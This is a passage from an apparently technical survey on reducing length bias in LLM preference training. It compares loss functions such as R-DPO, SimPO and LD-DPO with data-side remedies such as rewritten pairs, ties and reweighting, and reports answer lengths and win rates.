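A different loss can usually shorten answers even when the preference pairs stay the same, as expected if the labels determine whether answers get longer or shorter and the loss affects by how much. In tests since 2024, losses designed to control length have mostly produced answers 1% to 40% shorter than DPO's on the same pairs. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on the starting model and the training settings. A few combinations made answers longer, and others cut them to a couple of words.

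### Three ways to discount length

Park and colleagues penalized length directly. Their method, R-DPO, starts from the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO and subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. The problem still has an exact solution, and the algebra that produced DPO now gives the same loss with one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

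The penalty has a plus sign because it stands for the part of the labellers' preference that length explains, leaving the implicit rewards to explain only the rest. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The term is then 1, which lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so the model learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

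Raising $\beta$ also shortens DPO's answers, but it does so by keeping the model close to its starting point, which limits what else it can learn. Park and colleagues compared models trained with a large $\beta$ to models trained with a small $\beta$ and the length penalty, on dialogue and summaries. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the chosen responses in the data. At the same average length, the models with the length penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

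SimPO divides by length instead of subtracting. Its score $s$ for a response is $\beta$ times the average log probability per token, and the chosen response has to win by a margin $\gamma$. A pair's weight in training is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma - (s_w - s_l)\big)$$

so it stays above one half until the difference in scores reaches the margin. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, the average log probability of the chosen response must be 0.56 higher, which makes its typical token about 1.75 times as probable as the rejected response's.

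An average log probability doesn't penalize length, though, and a response padded with predictable stock phrases can still outscore a compact one. If ten tokens have an average log probability of −1.0 and the next ten average −0.2, the whole response averages −0.6, which is higher than the first ten tokens would score alone.

Some developers average the log ratios but keep DPO's reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes this method with $\beta = 5$. This value is less extreme than it looks, because averaging divides each token's log ratio by the length of the response. In a 50-token response, each log ratio is multiplied by 5/50, the same as in ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

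LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, discounts only the part of the longer response that extends past the length of the shorter one. If $m$ is the length of the shorter response, the method replaces a response's log probability with

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m} \log \pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t}) \;+\; a \sum_{t > m} \log \pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $a$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens altogether. With $a = 0.5$, a 300-token response paired with a 100-token one counts as if it had 200 tokens. Liu and colleagues did not want to remove the extra tokens completely because some of them carry content that people value.

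### The same pairs under different losses

Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with several losses and tested them on AlpacaEval. Their own loss, SamPO, compares equal numbers of randomly drawn tokens.

| Training | Tulu2-13B: tokens | Tulu2-13B: length-controlled win rate | Llama3-8B-Instruct: tokens | Llama3-8B-Instruct: length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 9.99% | 421 | 22.92% |
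| DPO | 372 | 15.02% | 422 | 23.20% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.40% | 377 | 27.44% |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.84% | 375 | 31.29% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.60% | 375 | 32.01% |

On Tulu2-13B, DPO lengthened answers by 110 tokens. R-DPO made answers slightly shorter than the starting model's, but it scored lower than DPO even after adjustment for length. SimPO added about a third fewer tokens than DPO and scored lower than the starting model. On the Llama model, DPO didn't lengthen answers, while the other three losses shortened them by about 11% and scored higher than DPO. The ranking of losses on one model would therefore have been a poor guide to their ranking on the other.

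SimPO's results also reflect different tuning. The other losses ran for three passes through the data with $\beta = 0.1$, but SimPO collapsed at those settings, so Lu and colleagues gave it one pass with $\beta = 2.5$. On Tulu2-13B, they also tried a version of DPO that averages the log ratios, rescales them by the mean length of the two responses and keeps the reference model. This version removed 81% of the length DPO had added, bringing the average answer to 283 tokens, and its win rate was 14.53%. Averaging can evidently shorten answers more than SimPO's results suggest, so SimPO's other changes or its settings must have offset some of the effect.

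Training settings can affect answer length more than the choice of loss does. Lu and colleagues trained the Llama model for one pass with SamPO at several values of $\beta$. Answers averaged 317 tokens at $\beta = 0.01$ and 420 at $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 103 tokens. Replacing DPO with any of the other losses in the table changed the length by only 45 to 47 tokens. A smaller $\beta$ made these answers shorter, whereas Park and colleagues found that it made DPO's answers longer. Both results make sense if a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further in whatever direction the data and the loss push it.

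Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison, also on UltraFeedback. From each of three model families, they used a base model, which they first trained to hold a conversation, and a model that its developer had already tuned for chat. The table gives average answer lengths on AlpacaEval, in tokens.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
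| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

Every alternative objective produced shorter answers than DPO on all six models. R-DPO cut length by 5–34%, LD-DPO by 8–39%, SimPO by 2–17% and SamPO by 1–15%. Shorter answers did not reliably score better. R-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on four models, SimPO on three, and SamPO, which shortened answers the least, on all six.

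LD-DPO had the highest win rate on every model, but Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $a$ for it and list only one setting for each of the other methods. The best value varied by model, from 0.3 for the Llama2 chat model to 0.6 for the Qwen2 chat model.

DPO lengthened the Llama3 chat model's answers by 21% here, although Lu and colleagues had found no change with the same dataset and $\beta$. The two runs differed in batch size and number of passes over the data. Even before DPO, the model's answers averaged 326 tokens in one study and 421 in the other, so the two groups probably also generated or counted text differently.

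In an experiment on the same Llama3 model, LD-DPO's effect came about equally from discounting long chosen responses and discounting long rejected ones. Compared with DPO, the first alone shortened answers by 41 tokens, the second alone by 42, and both together by 85. The result for rejected responses is surprising. Making long rejected responses less likely ought to teach a model to be brief, so doing this more weakly should make answers longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that, with the rejected responses discounted, training concentrates on making the shorter, chosen response more likely.

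### Answers that became too short

In Lu and colleagues' study, answers shortened most in a small model, Pythia-2.8B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the model's answers after preference training with its answers before. Answers averaged 15 tokens and won 79% of comparisons after SimPO, versus 250 tokens and 74% after DPO. The study capped answers at 256 tokens, so many of DPO's were probably cut off. R-DPO's answers averaged 246 tokens, so the cap may also hide any shortening it achieved.

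Many of the SimPO model's answers left out what the user needed. In one case, the dataset's preferred response offered to provide some links, and the SimPO model replied only "Sure!"

GPT-4 is known for favouring long answers, so it is surprising that it preferred these very short ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the test's binary format is the reason. A win rate measures which of two answers is better, not whether either is good enough, so an almost empty answer can win if the other is bad. Here the other answers came from a small model with little training in following instructions, and their greater length probably gave the judge more to object to.

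Summaries of Reddit posts gave the opposite result. SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens and won only 33% of comparisons, while DPO's averaged 54 tokens and won 61%. Some of SimPO's summaries were also ungrammatical. Summaries can be compared with their source text, which may make missing content easier to notice.

A judge's length bias therefore depends on the task and the competing answer, rather than being a fixed bonus per word. The length-controlled win rate would not have solved this problem, because it corrects for padding but does not test whether a short answer is sufficient.

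SamPO also shortened answers too much in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), where it reduced them to two words on a reading-comprehension test and left out the reasoning that should have supported them.

### What later tests found

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found smaller effects for SimPO than its reputation suggests, though *SteadyThought* (2026) still describes it as an effective remedy for length bias. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compared SimPO with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, using the same pairs for both losses on each model. SimPO's answers were 8% shorter than DPO's on both models. On Gemma, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO (73.1% against 66.9%) but a lower uncorrected one (66.1% against 70.4%).

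Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found smaller reductions in length on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. SimPO's answers were 5–7% shorter than DPO's on a 1-billion-parameter model and 1–3% shorter on an 8-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, a reward model preferred SimPO's answers to DPO's about 60% of the time, but SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly lower than DPO's, 15.3% against 16.4%.

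Khorasani and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of averaging. They trained their own variant of DPO with and without dividing each log ratio by the response's length, and kept the reference model in both versions. Dividing by length made answers 4–8% shorter, although they also had to rescale $\beta$.

Changing the objective can also make answers longer. In the same tests, a method that adjusts $\beta$ during training made the 8-billion-parameter model's answers more than twice as long as DPO's, and the judge preferred DPO's answers about 91% of the time. Khorasani and colleagues had not fully retuned the rival methods, so poor settings may partly explain this result. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports that on Mistral-7B-Base, SimPO's answers were 13% longer than DPO's, while SamPO's were 16% shorter.

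Ferrara and colleagues built the annotators' personal biases into the loss. Their method, BA-DPO, has nearly the same form as R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \theta_k\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a response at least 1.5 times as long as the other and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias towards such responses. Developers must set R-DPO's $\alpha$ by hand, whereas training adjusts $\theta_k$ together with the model. On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added, with no loss in judged quality. The same term can correct for formatting or any other attribute that developers can detect in a response.

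#### The baseline and the settings

How much a new loss appears to achieve also depends on how well its developers tuned DPO. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. The best combination raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 46.4%, while average length fell from 1,976 characters to 1,933. Their alternative to DPO gave shorter answers in 12 of the 16 combinations, but with both methods at their best settings, its answers averaged only 25 characters shorter than DPO's.

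SimPO's low win rate on Tulu2-13B was not typical either. *ConfPO* (2025) retrained SimPO in four settings and compared it with DPO and R-DPO models that SimPO's developers had released in 2024. SimPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 win rates.

Li (2026) ran a larger controlled comparison in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, but measured accuracy on school mathematics problems, not answer length. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of the DPO variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO.

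Li lists $\beta = 0.1$ for the experiments and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. If SimPO used both values, the chosen response's average log probability per token had to be 5 higher than the rejected response's to reach the margin, which would make its typical token about 150 times as probable. Few pairs could reach that, so nearly all would keep updating the model at close to full strength. Lu and colleagues had seen SimPO collapse at the same $\beta$, so the poor result on the smaller model may be due more to the settings than to the loss.

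### Fitting the length bias in a reward model

Developers who train a separate reward model can remove its length bias before a language model learns from its scores. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead train a small network to learn how the bias varies with length.

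Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs and let it pick up whatever length bias the pairs contain.
2. They train a small network $f$ that receives only a response's length, and adjust it until its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. The result is a curve showing how the score varies with length.
3. They train the reward model further on the same pairs, with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the curve. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so the curve keeps up with the changing bias.

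The loss in the third stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \big|\operatorname{corr}\big(r(x,y),\, f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

The method trains the reward model until the curve no longer predicts the score, rather than subtracting the curve from it. The first term preserves the model's ability to rank responses.

Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A constant per-token penalty large enough to cancel the early rise would therefore penalize a 400-token response for extra length that had not raised its score.

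Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 of Anthropic's dialogue pairs and tested how often the models ranked the chosen response first. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
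| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When the better response was shorter, the ordinary Gemma reward model picked it less than half the time. FiMi-RM raised accuracy on those pairs by almost 19 points but lowered it by about 12 points on the others. Overall accuracy hardly changed for either model, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed both the bias and its removal.

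Zhao and colleagues then had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and the reward model pick the best. With FiMi-RM, the selected answers averaged 125 tokens instead of 148 for Qwen, and 123 instead of 179 for Gemma. Length-controlled win rates against the model's ordinary answers rose by about four points for both. A constant penalty per token shortened answers less, to averages of 144 and 158 tokens, and changed win rates little.

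They also used the reward models to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained language models on the new labels with ordinary DPO. Answers were 31% shorter for Qwen and 29% shorter for Gemma than with labels from the ordinary reward model. But relabelling changes the data, so these figures don't measure how much a new objective shortens answers when the pairs stay the same. In the selection test, which does measure this, the reductions were 16% and 31%.

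Training for zero correlation between reward and length assumes that good answers are no longer than bad ones on average. Zhao and colleagues question this themselves, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. If better answers tend to be longer, the reward model can reach zero correlation only by marking answers down for being long, which is also the drawback of balancing chosen and rejected lengths in the data.

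## How much does better data shorten answers when the objective stays the same?

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often can teach a model to penalize length, so researchers have looked for data that corrects length bias more precisely. In one test, retraining a reward model on rewritten pairs shortened a language model's answers by 45%. Much of the other evidence is less direct, such as how a reward model ranks long and short responses, whether a model keeps to a word limit, or whether it ignores irrelevant details in a made-up task.

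### Rewriting responses at another length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed length and content separately. They took pairs in which the longer response had won and asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the responses in two ways. One kind of rewrite keeps the meaning and changes the length. The other keeps the length and makes the content worse. An invented example for the prompt "Why does bread rise?" shows both:

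| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| A, the original winner | Bread rises because of yeast. Yeast is what makes it rise: it feeds on sugar and gives off gas, and this gas is the reason the dough gets bigger. |
| B, the original loser | Yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, which the stretchy dough traps. |
| A with the same meaning, cut to B's length | Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas, so the dough gets bigger. |
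| A with worse content at the same length | Bread rises because of yeast. Yeast is what makes it rise: it feeds on salt and gives off water, and this water is the reason the dough gets bigger. |

The method then has three steps:

1. A reward model scores the original pair and several versions with altered lengths. If it prefers A to B but prefers B to the shortened A, its preference has flipped because of length alone.
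2. If more than half of these comparisons flip, the pair counts as length-biased. This happened with 47% of about 50,000 pairs.
3. For each biased pair, the new training data includes B as the winner over the shortened A, and A as the winner over its worsened version.

In both kinds of training pair, the two responses are at least roughly the same length, so length cannot predict the winner. But the biased reward model decides that B is better than the shortened A once the lengths match, and no person confirms it. Its preference could also flip because the shortening removed something useful, although Kim and colleagues used a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning.

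The original reward model agreed with human voters on only 24.9% of the Chatbot Arena pairs in which they had preferred a much shorter response. Retraining raised this to 49.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also close to guessing. Retraining therefore removed a strong bias towards long responses, but these tests do not show that the reward model had learned to recognize good ones.

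The results for the language model were better. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with each reward model. With the retrained reward model, its answers were 45% shorter. Its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. It is unclear how a reward model that scored near chance produced such a gain, but shorter answers may have given a small model fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

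Training with the biased reward model left answers about as long as they were after the language model had learned to imitate example answers, so the new data reduced verbosity that came from that earlier stage. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) also reports shorter answers from a method that aims to stop preference biases from building up during training.

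### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The RRM method, short for robust reward model, needs no rewriting. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, started from the idea that the quality of a response depends on the prompt, while its length and formatting are the same whatever the prompt is. They therefore paired prompts with responses written for other prompts and labelled the new pairs by two rules:

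- A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt. For "Why does bread rise?", even the short answer about yeast beats a long essay on the Suez Canal.
- Two responses written for other prompts tie. For the bread prompt, the Suez essay and a one-line tip on handwriting are equally useless.

Shuffling the dataset twice gives each prompt four borrowed responses in addition to its own two. These six responses form 15 pairs, 14 of them new. The borrowed responses come from the same dataset, so they are on average as long as the prompt's own, and winners and losers in the new pairs have the same average length. If chosen responses were 30 words longer than rejected ones in the original pairs, the average difference over all 15 pairs would be only 2 words.

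Most of the new pairs are easy, however, because a model only has to detect which response is on topic. The tied responses may also differ in quality. If the Suez essay is better written than the handwriting tip, calling them equal can train a reward model to give less weight to good writing as well as to length.

The RRM reward model, built on Gemma-2-9B, scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for one trained on the original pairs. The difference was larger between language models trained with DPO using the two reward models. Using RRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10. These are gains in judged quality, and a length-controlled win rate does not measure how much shorter the answers became.

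Kim and colleagues group RRM with response-conditioned modelling, a 2025 method from Cai and colleagues, because both use pairs that control length only loosely. They think such pairs can leave a reward model unable to separate length from content.

### Putting a word limit in the prompt

Another approach lets the user decide the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, adds length limits such as "Answer the following instruction using 85 words or less" to prompts in existing preference data, which can change which response should be preferred.

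Suppose the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one has 60. The method makes two new pairs from them. With a limit of 130 words, both responses comply, so the label stays the same. With a limit drawn at random between 60 and 120, say 85, the longer response is over the limit, so the method reverses the label. If the chosen response is the shorter one, the label stays the same in both new pairs. The model trains on the original and new pairs together with ordinary DPO.

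This data teaches a model to obey length limits, which models often failed to do at the time. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts in a length-limited version of AlpacaEval, and Claude 3 Opus did so on 37%. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), training on the new pairs lowered the violation rate and raised win rates on length-limited tests without harming results on standard tasks.

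But the original pairs keep their labels, which favor the longer response in 64% of cases where the lengths clearly differ. A model can therefore learn to be brief when asked and remain wordy otherwise. In one example that fits this, a trained Llama-3-8B model asked for help with handwriting wrote 12, 31 and 70 words under limits of 20, 40 and 80, and 456 words without a limit.

### Adding ties

One could make a tie for length by pairing two answers that say the same thing at different lengths, such as "Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas" and "Yeast, as it happens, feeds on sugar and, in doing so, gives off gas," and flipping a coin to decide which one to mark as chosen.

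The random label is essential. If the shorter response always won, the ties would teach a model to prefer short answers, including to questions that need long ones. With random labels, no rule about length can predict the winner. If $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the DPO loss averaged over both possible labels is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

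This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $m$ is zero, and rises to 1.13 when $m$ is 2 or −2. Training on ties therefore brings the two responses' rewards closer together. Since the responses differ only in the spurious feature, this changes only that feature's weight. Moya and colleagues proved that training on ties reduces reliance on spurious features in their simplified log-linear model of DPO.

Their formula also shows how ties differ from balancing. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which better responses tend to be longer, but 30% of the training data now consists of ties. The two responses in a tie differ in length twice as much as those in an ordinary pair. Weights are in units of $2/\beta$.

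| Mean length difference in ordinary pairs | Length weight without ties | Length weight with ties | Quality weight without ties | Quality weight with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (labels favor length) | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 0.02 (labels judge quality alone) | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0 (balanced lengths) | −0.027 | −0.008 | 0.053 | 0.044 |

Ties shrink the length weight towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. They have no effect when the labels are fair, and they partly undo the length penalty that balancing creates. The quality weight changes only because length no longer substitutes for quality or counteracts it.

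Randomly labeling tied pairs removes the reward for padding but does not train the model to avoid it. This is a limitation because a reader would probably prefer the plain sentence about yeast to the padded one.

#### The hotel test

Moya and colleagues tested ties on their hotel task, where irrelevant attributes such as lobby size correlate with quality in the training data. For each tie, they took two hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the most attractive irrelevant attributes and the other the least attractive, and assigned the label at random. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with and without added ties.

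| Test data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlation removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties made up 30% of the data in this comparison. In a separate test with different proportions, a 10% share raised accuracy on the reversed data by 11 points, about half of the gain from a 50% share. Accuracy on the reversed data also depended on how the ties were built. It reached only 76.9% when the irrelevant attributes in the ties still tracked the small remaining differences in quality.

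The hotel task supports the mechanism, but it is synthetic and does not measure answer length, so it gives no estimate of how much ties would shorten answers. A program can change the task's irrelevant attributes without altering anything else, whereas the length of a real answer is hard to change without also changing its content.

#### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs first, used it to score candidate ties, and kept those with the largest difference in implicit reward between the two responses. They then trained a new model from the start on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

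The experiments used a new version of the hotel task and a task with real conversations. In the conversations, the safe response was always the correct choice, but it usually contained more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe one. A tie paired the safe response with a copy that had no emojis. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table gives accuracy when the spurious correlation was reversed.

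| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | Selected ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

Without ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel data was only 30.5%. A model could also score high on reversed data by learning the opposite shortcut, such as preferring fewer emojis. But selected ties also gave higher accuracy than random ones when the irrelevant features carried no information, so that neither shortcut would help. In that test on hotels, accuracy was 92.9% with 500 selected ties and 85.7% with 500 random ones.

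Using the whole pool did not lower accuracy on ordinary hotel data, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary emoji data from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected because the emojis predict the right answer in that data.

Continuing to train a finished model on ties is a poor substitute for training a new model on them. When the researchers tried it, accuracy improved, but the model still gave very different rewards to the two items in a tie. On hotels, the mean squared difference between those rewards was 27.4 before any ties, 32.8 after continued training on all 2,000 ties, and 0.5 after training a new model on the same ties.

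In both tasks, accuracy is how often the model ranked two given responses correctly. The emoji task is closer to ordinary chat than the hotel task, but neither shows how the length of the model's own answers would change.

### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each of 74,508 existing preference pairs affected a reward model's length and formatting bias, then changed each pair's weight without adding new pairs.

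They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which contains correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct response is the more elaborate one in Easy comparisons and the less elaborate one in Hard comparisons. A reward model that favors elaborate responses therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original data. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of that model and checked whether the versions that fit a given training pair better also did better on Easy or Hard. The result, called the pair's susceptibility, estimates how the benchmark losses would change if the pair were given more weight. They used these estimates to solve for weights that should lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

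Reweighting is an algorithmic remedy, but Wang and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 5.3% of pairs that received a negative weight. Swapping is a data-side remedy, so the results reflect both kinds.

| Reward model accuracy | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, both responses in the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
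| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, while accuracy when the compared responses had the same style hardly changed. The reward model had become less sensitive to style without getting better at judging content. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so new tests might show a smaller benefit.

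The new weights lowered accuracy by 44 points in the Easy comparisons on harmless questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Extra length was a sign of quality in these pairs, but the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring them to full weight reduced the loss to 13 points and kept the gain on Hard. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject area, nearly avoided the problem, but it gained only 10.2 points on Hard and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

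When Wang and colleagues based the weights only on the difference in length, the reward model overcorrected. It did better on Hard than on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more. They did not train a language model with any of these reward models, so the effect on answer length is unknown.

### What the data costs

| Method | Original pairs | New or changed pairs | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
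| Rewriting at another length | 50,000 | 412,286, selected from about 945,000 | About 19 comparisons generated with GPT-4o-mini for each original pair |
| Borrowed responses (RRM) | Any preference dataset | Up to 14 per original pair | Longer training |
| Word limits | 3,200 | 5,954 | Almost none, since a program adds the limits |
| Ties, hotel test | 5,000 | About 2,100 | Finding or making equally good responses |
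| Selected ties | 5,000 | 300 to 500, from a pool of 2,000 | A first training run and scoring the pool |
| Susceptibility reweighting | 74,508 | None added, all reweighted | About 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, plus retraining |

Susceptibility weights computed on one model can be reused on others, which avoids recomputing them each time. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The usual alternative is to collect and filter far more data. Wang and colleagues cite a project that selected 26 million pairs from 40 million to make its reward models robust to length and formatting.

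A program can easily create ties, or pairs of equally good responses, by swapping a hotel's lobby size or deleting an emoji. Making a real answer longer without changing its quality is harder. That would require a language model to write each version and a reliable check that the two are equally good, and these steps are also most of the work of rewriting responses.

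## Which works better against verbosity in direct comparisons?

Training on rewritten preference pairs shortened one model's answers by 45%, and new loss functions have mostly shortened answers by 1% to 40%. These figures are not enough to rank the two kinds of remedy, because they come from different models, datasets and baselines. Few researchers have tested both kinds in the same experiment and measured answer length, and their results do not clearly favor either. In the closest comparison, balancing the data shortened answers far more than changing the reward model did, but it shortened them too much, and a judge preferred the longer answers of the model with neither remedy.

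### Balanced data against a split reward model

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Each reward model started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model.

The data-side remedy keeps the loss function the same and balances the preference pairs by length in steps of 10 tokens. For example, for every pair in which the chosen response is 40 to 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the balanced data has another in which it is 40 to 50 tokens shorter.

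The algorithmic remedy was ODIN, which keeps all the pairs and changes the reward model's structure. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, on a shared network. Training pushes one head's score to rise with length and the other's to be unrelated to length. Developers then discard the length head and use only the other in reinforcement learning.

The table also includes an adaptive method that Bu and colleagues developed themselves.

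| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Errors when the chosen response was longer | Errors when it was shorter | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | −0.02 |

Reward models trained with balancing and with ODIN performed almost the same. Both methods removed the strong link between length and score, but lost a few points of accuracy. Bu and colleagues also tried two other test sets and two other starting models. Across the five tests, the two methods were never more than 1.2 points apart, with balancing ahead in three and ODIN in two.

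The plain reward model's error rates imply that people chose the longer response in about 60% of the pairs. Always picking the longer response would therefore be about as accurate as either debiased model. But accuracy here means agreement with the human labels, which may be biased toward length. If some labellers rewarded padding, a reward model that correctly ignores padding will disagree with them and lose accuracy.

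Bu and colleagues interpret the errors differently. They call the pairs with a longer chosen response "length-sensitive" and treat them as questions on which people wanted more detail. On that reading, failures on questions that deserve a long answer more than doubled under both remedies. But they sorted the pairs only by which response was longer, so this group mixes questions that need detail with questions on which padding misled a labeller.

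#### What the language models learned

Bu and colleagues then trained Vicuna-7B by reinforcement learning with each reward model. They used GPT-4o to compare the other models' answers with those of the model trained on the plain reward.

| Language model | Average tokens | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Plain reward | 261 | – | – | – |
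| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The plain reward added 63 tokens to the average answer. ODIN removed 55 of them, leaving answers about as long as they were before reinforcement learning. Balancing removed more than twice the 63 tokens, so answers ended up 37% shorter than the starting model's.

Balancing can teach a reward model to penalize length, which fits the balanced reward model's slightly negative correlation with length. But ODIN's correlation was almost as negative, and the language model trained with it did not write shorter responses. A reward model's correlation with length on existing responses is evidently a poor guide to what happens in reinforcement learning, where the language model writes new responses and drifts towards whatever scores well.

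The win rates seem to come from only 100 test prompts, 50 in each half, since every share within a half is a multiple of 2%. If so, ODIN loses to the plain model by three answers, which could easily be chance. The balanced model loses by 20 answers, a gap that two equally good models would produce only about 2% of the time.

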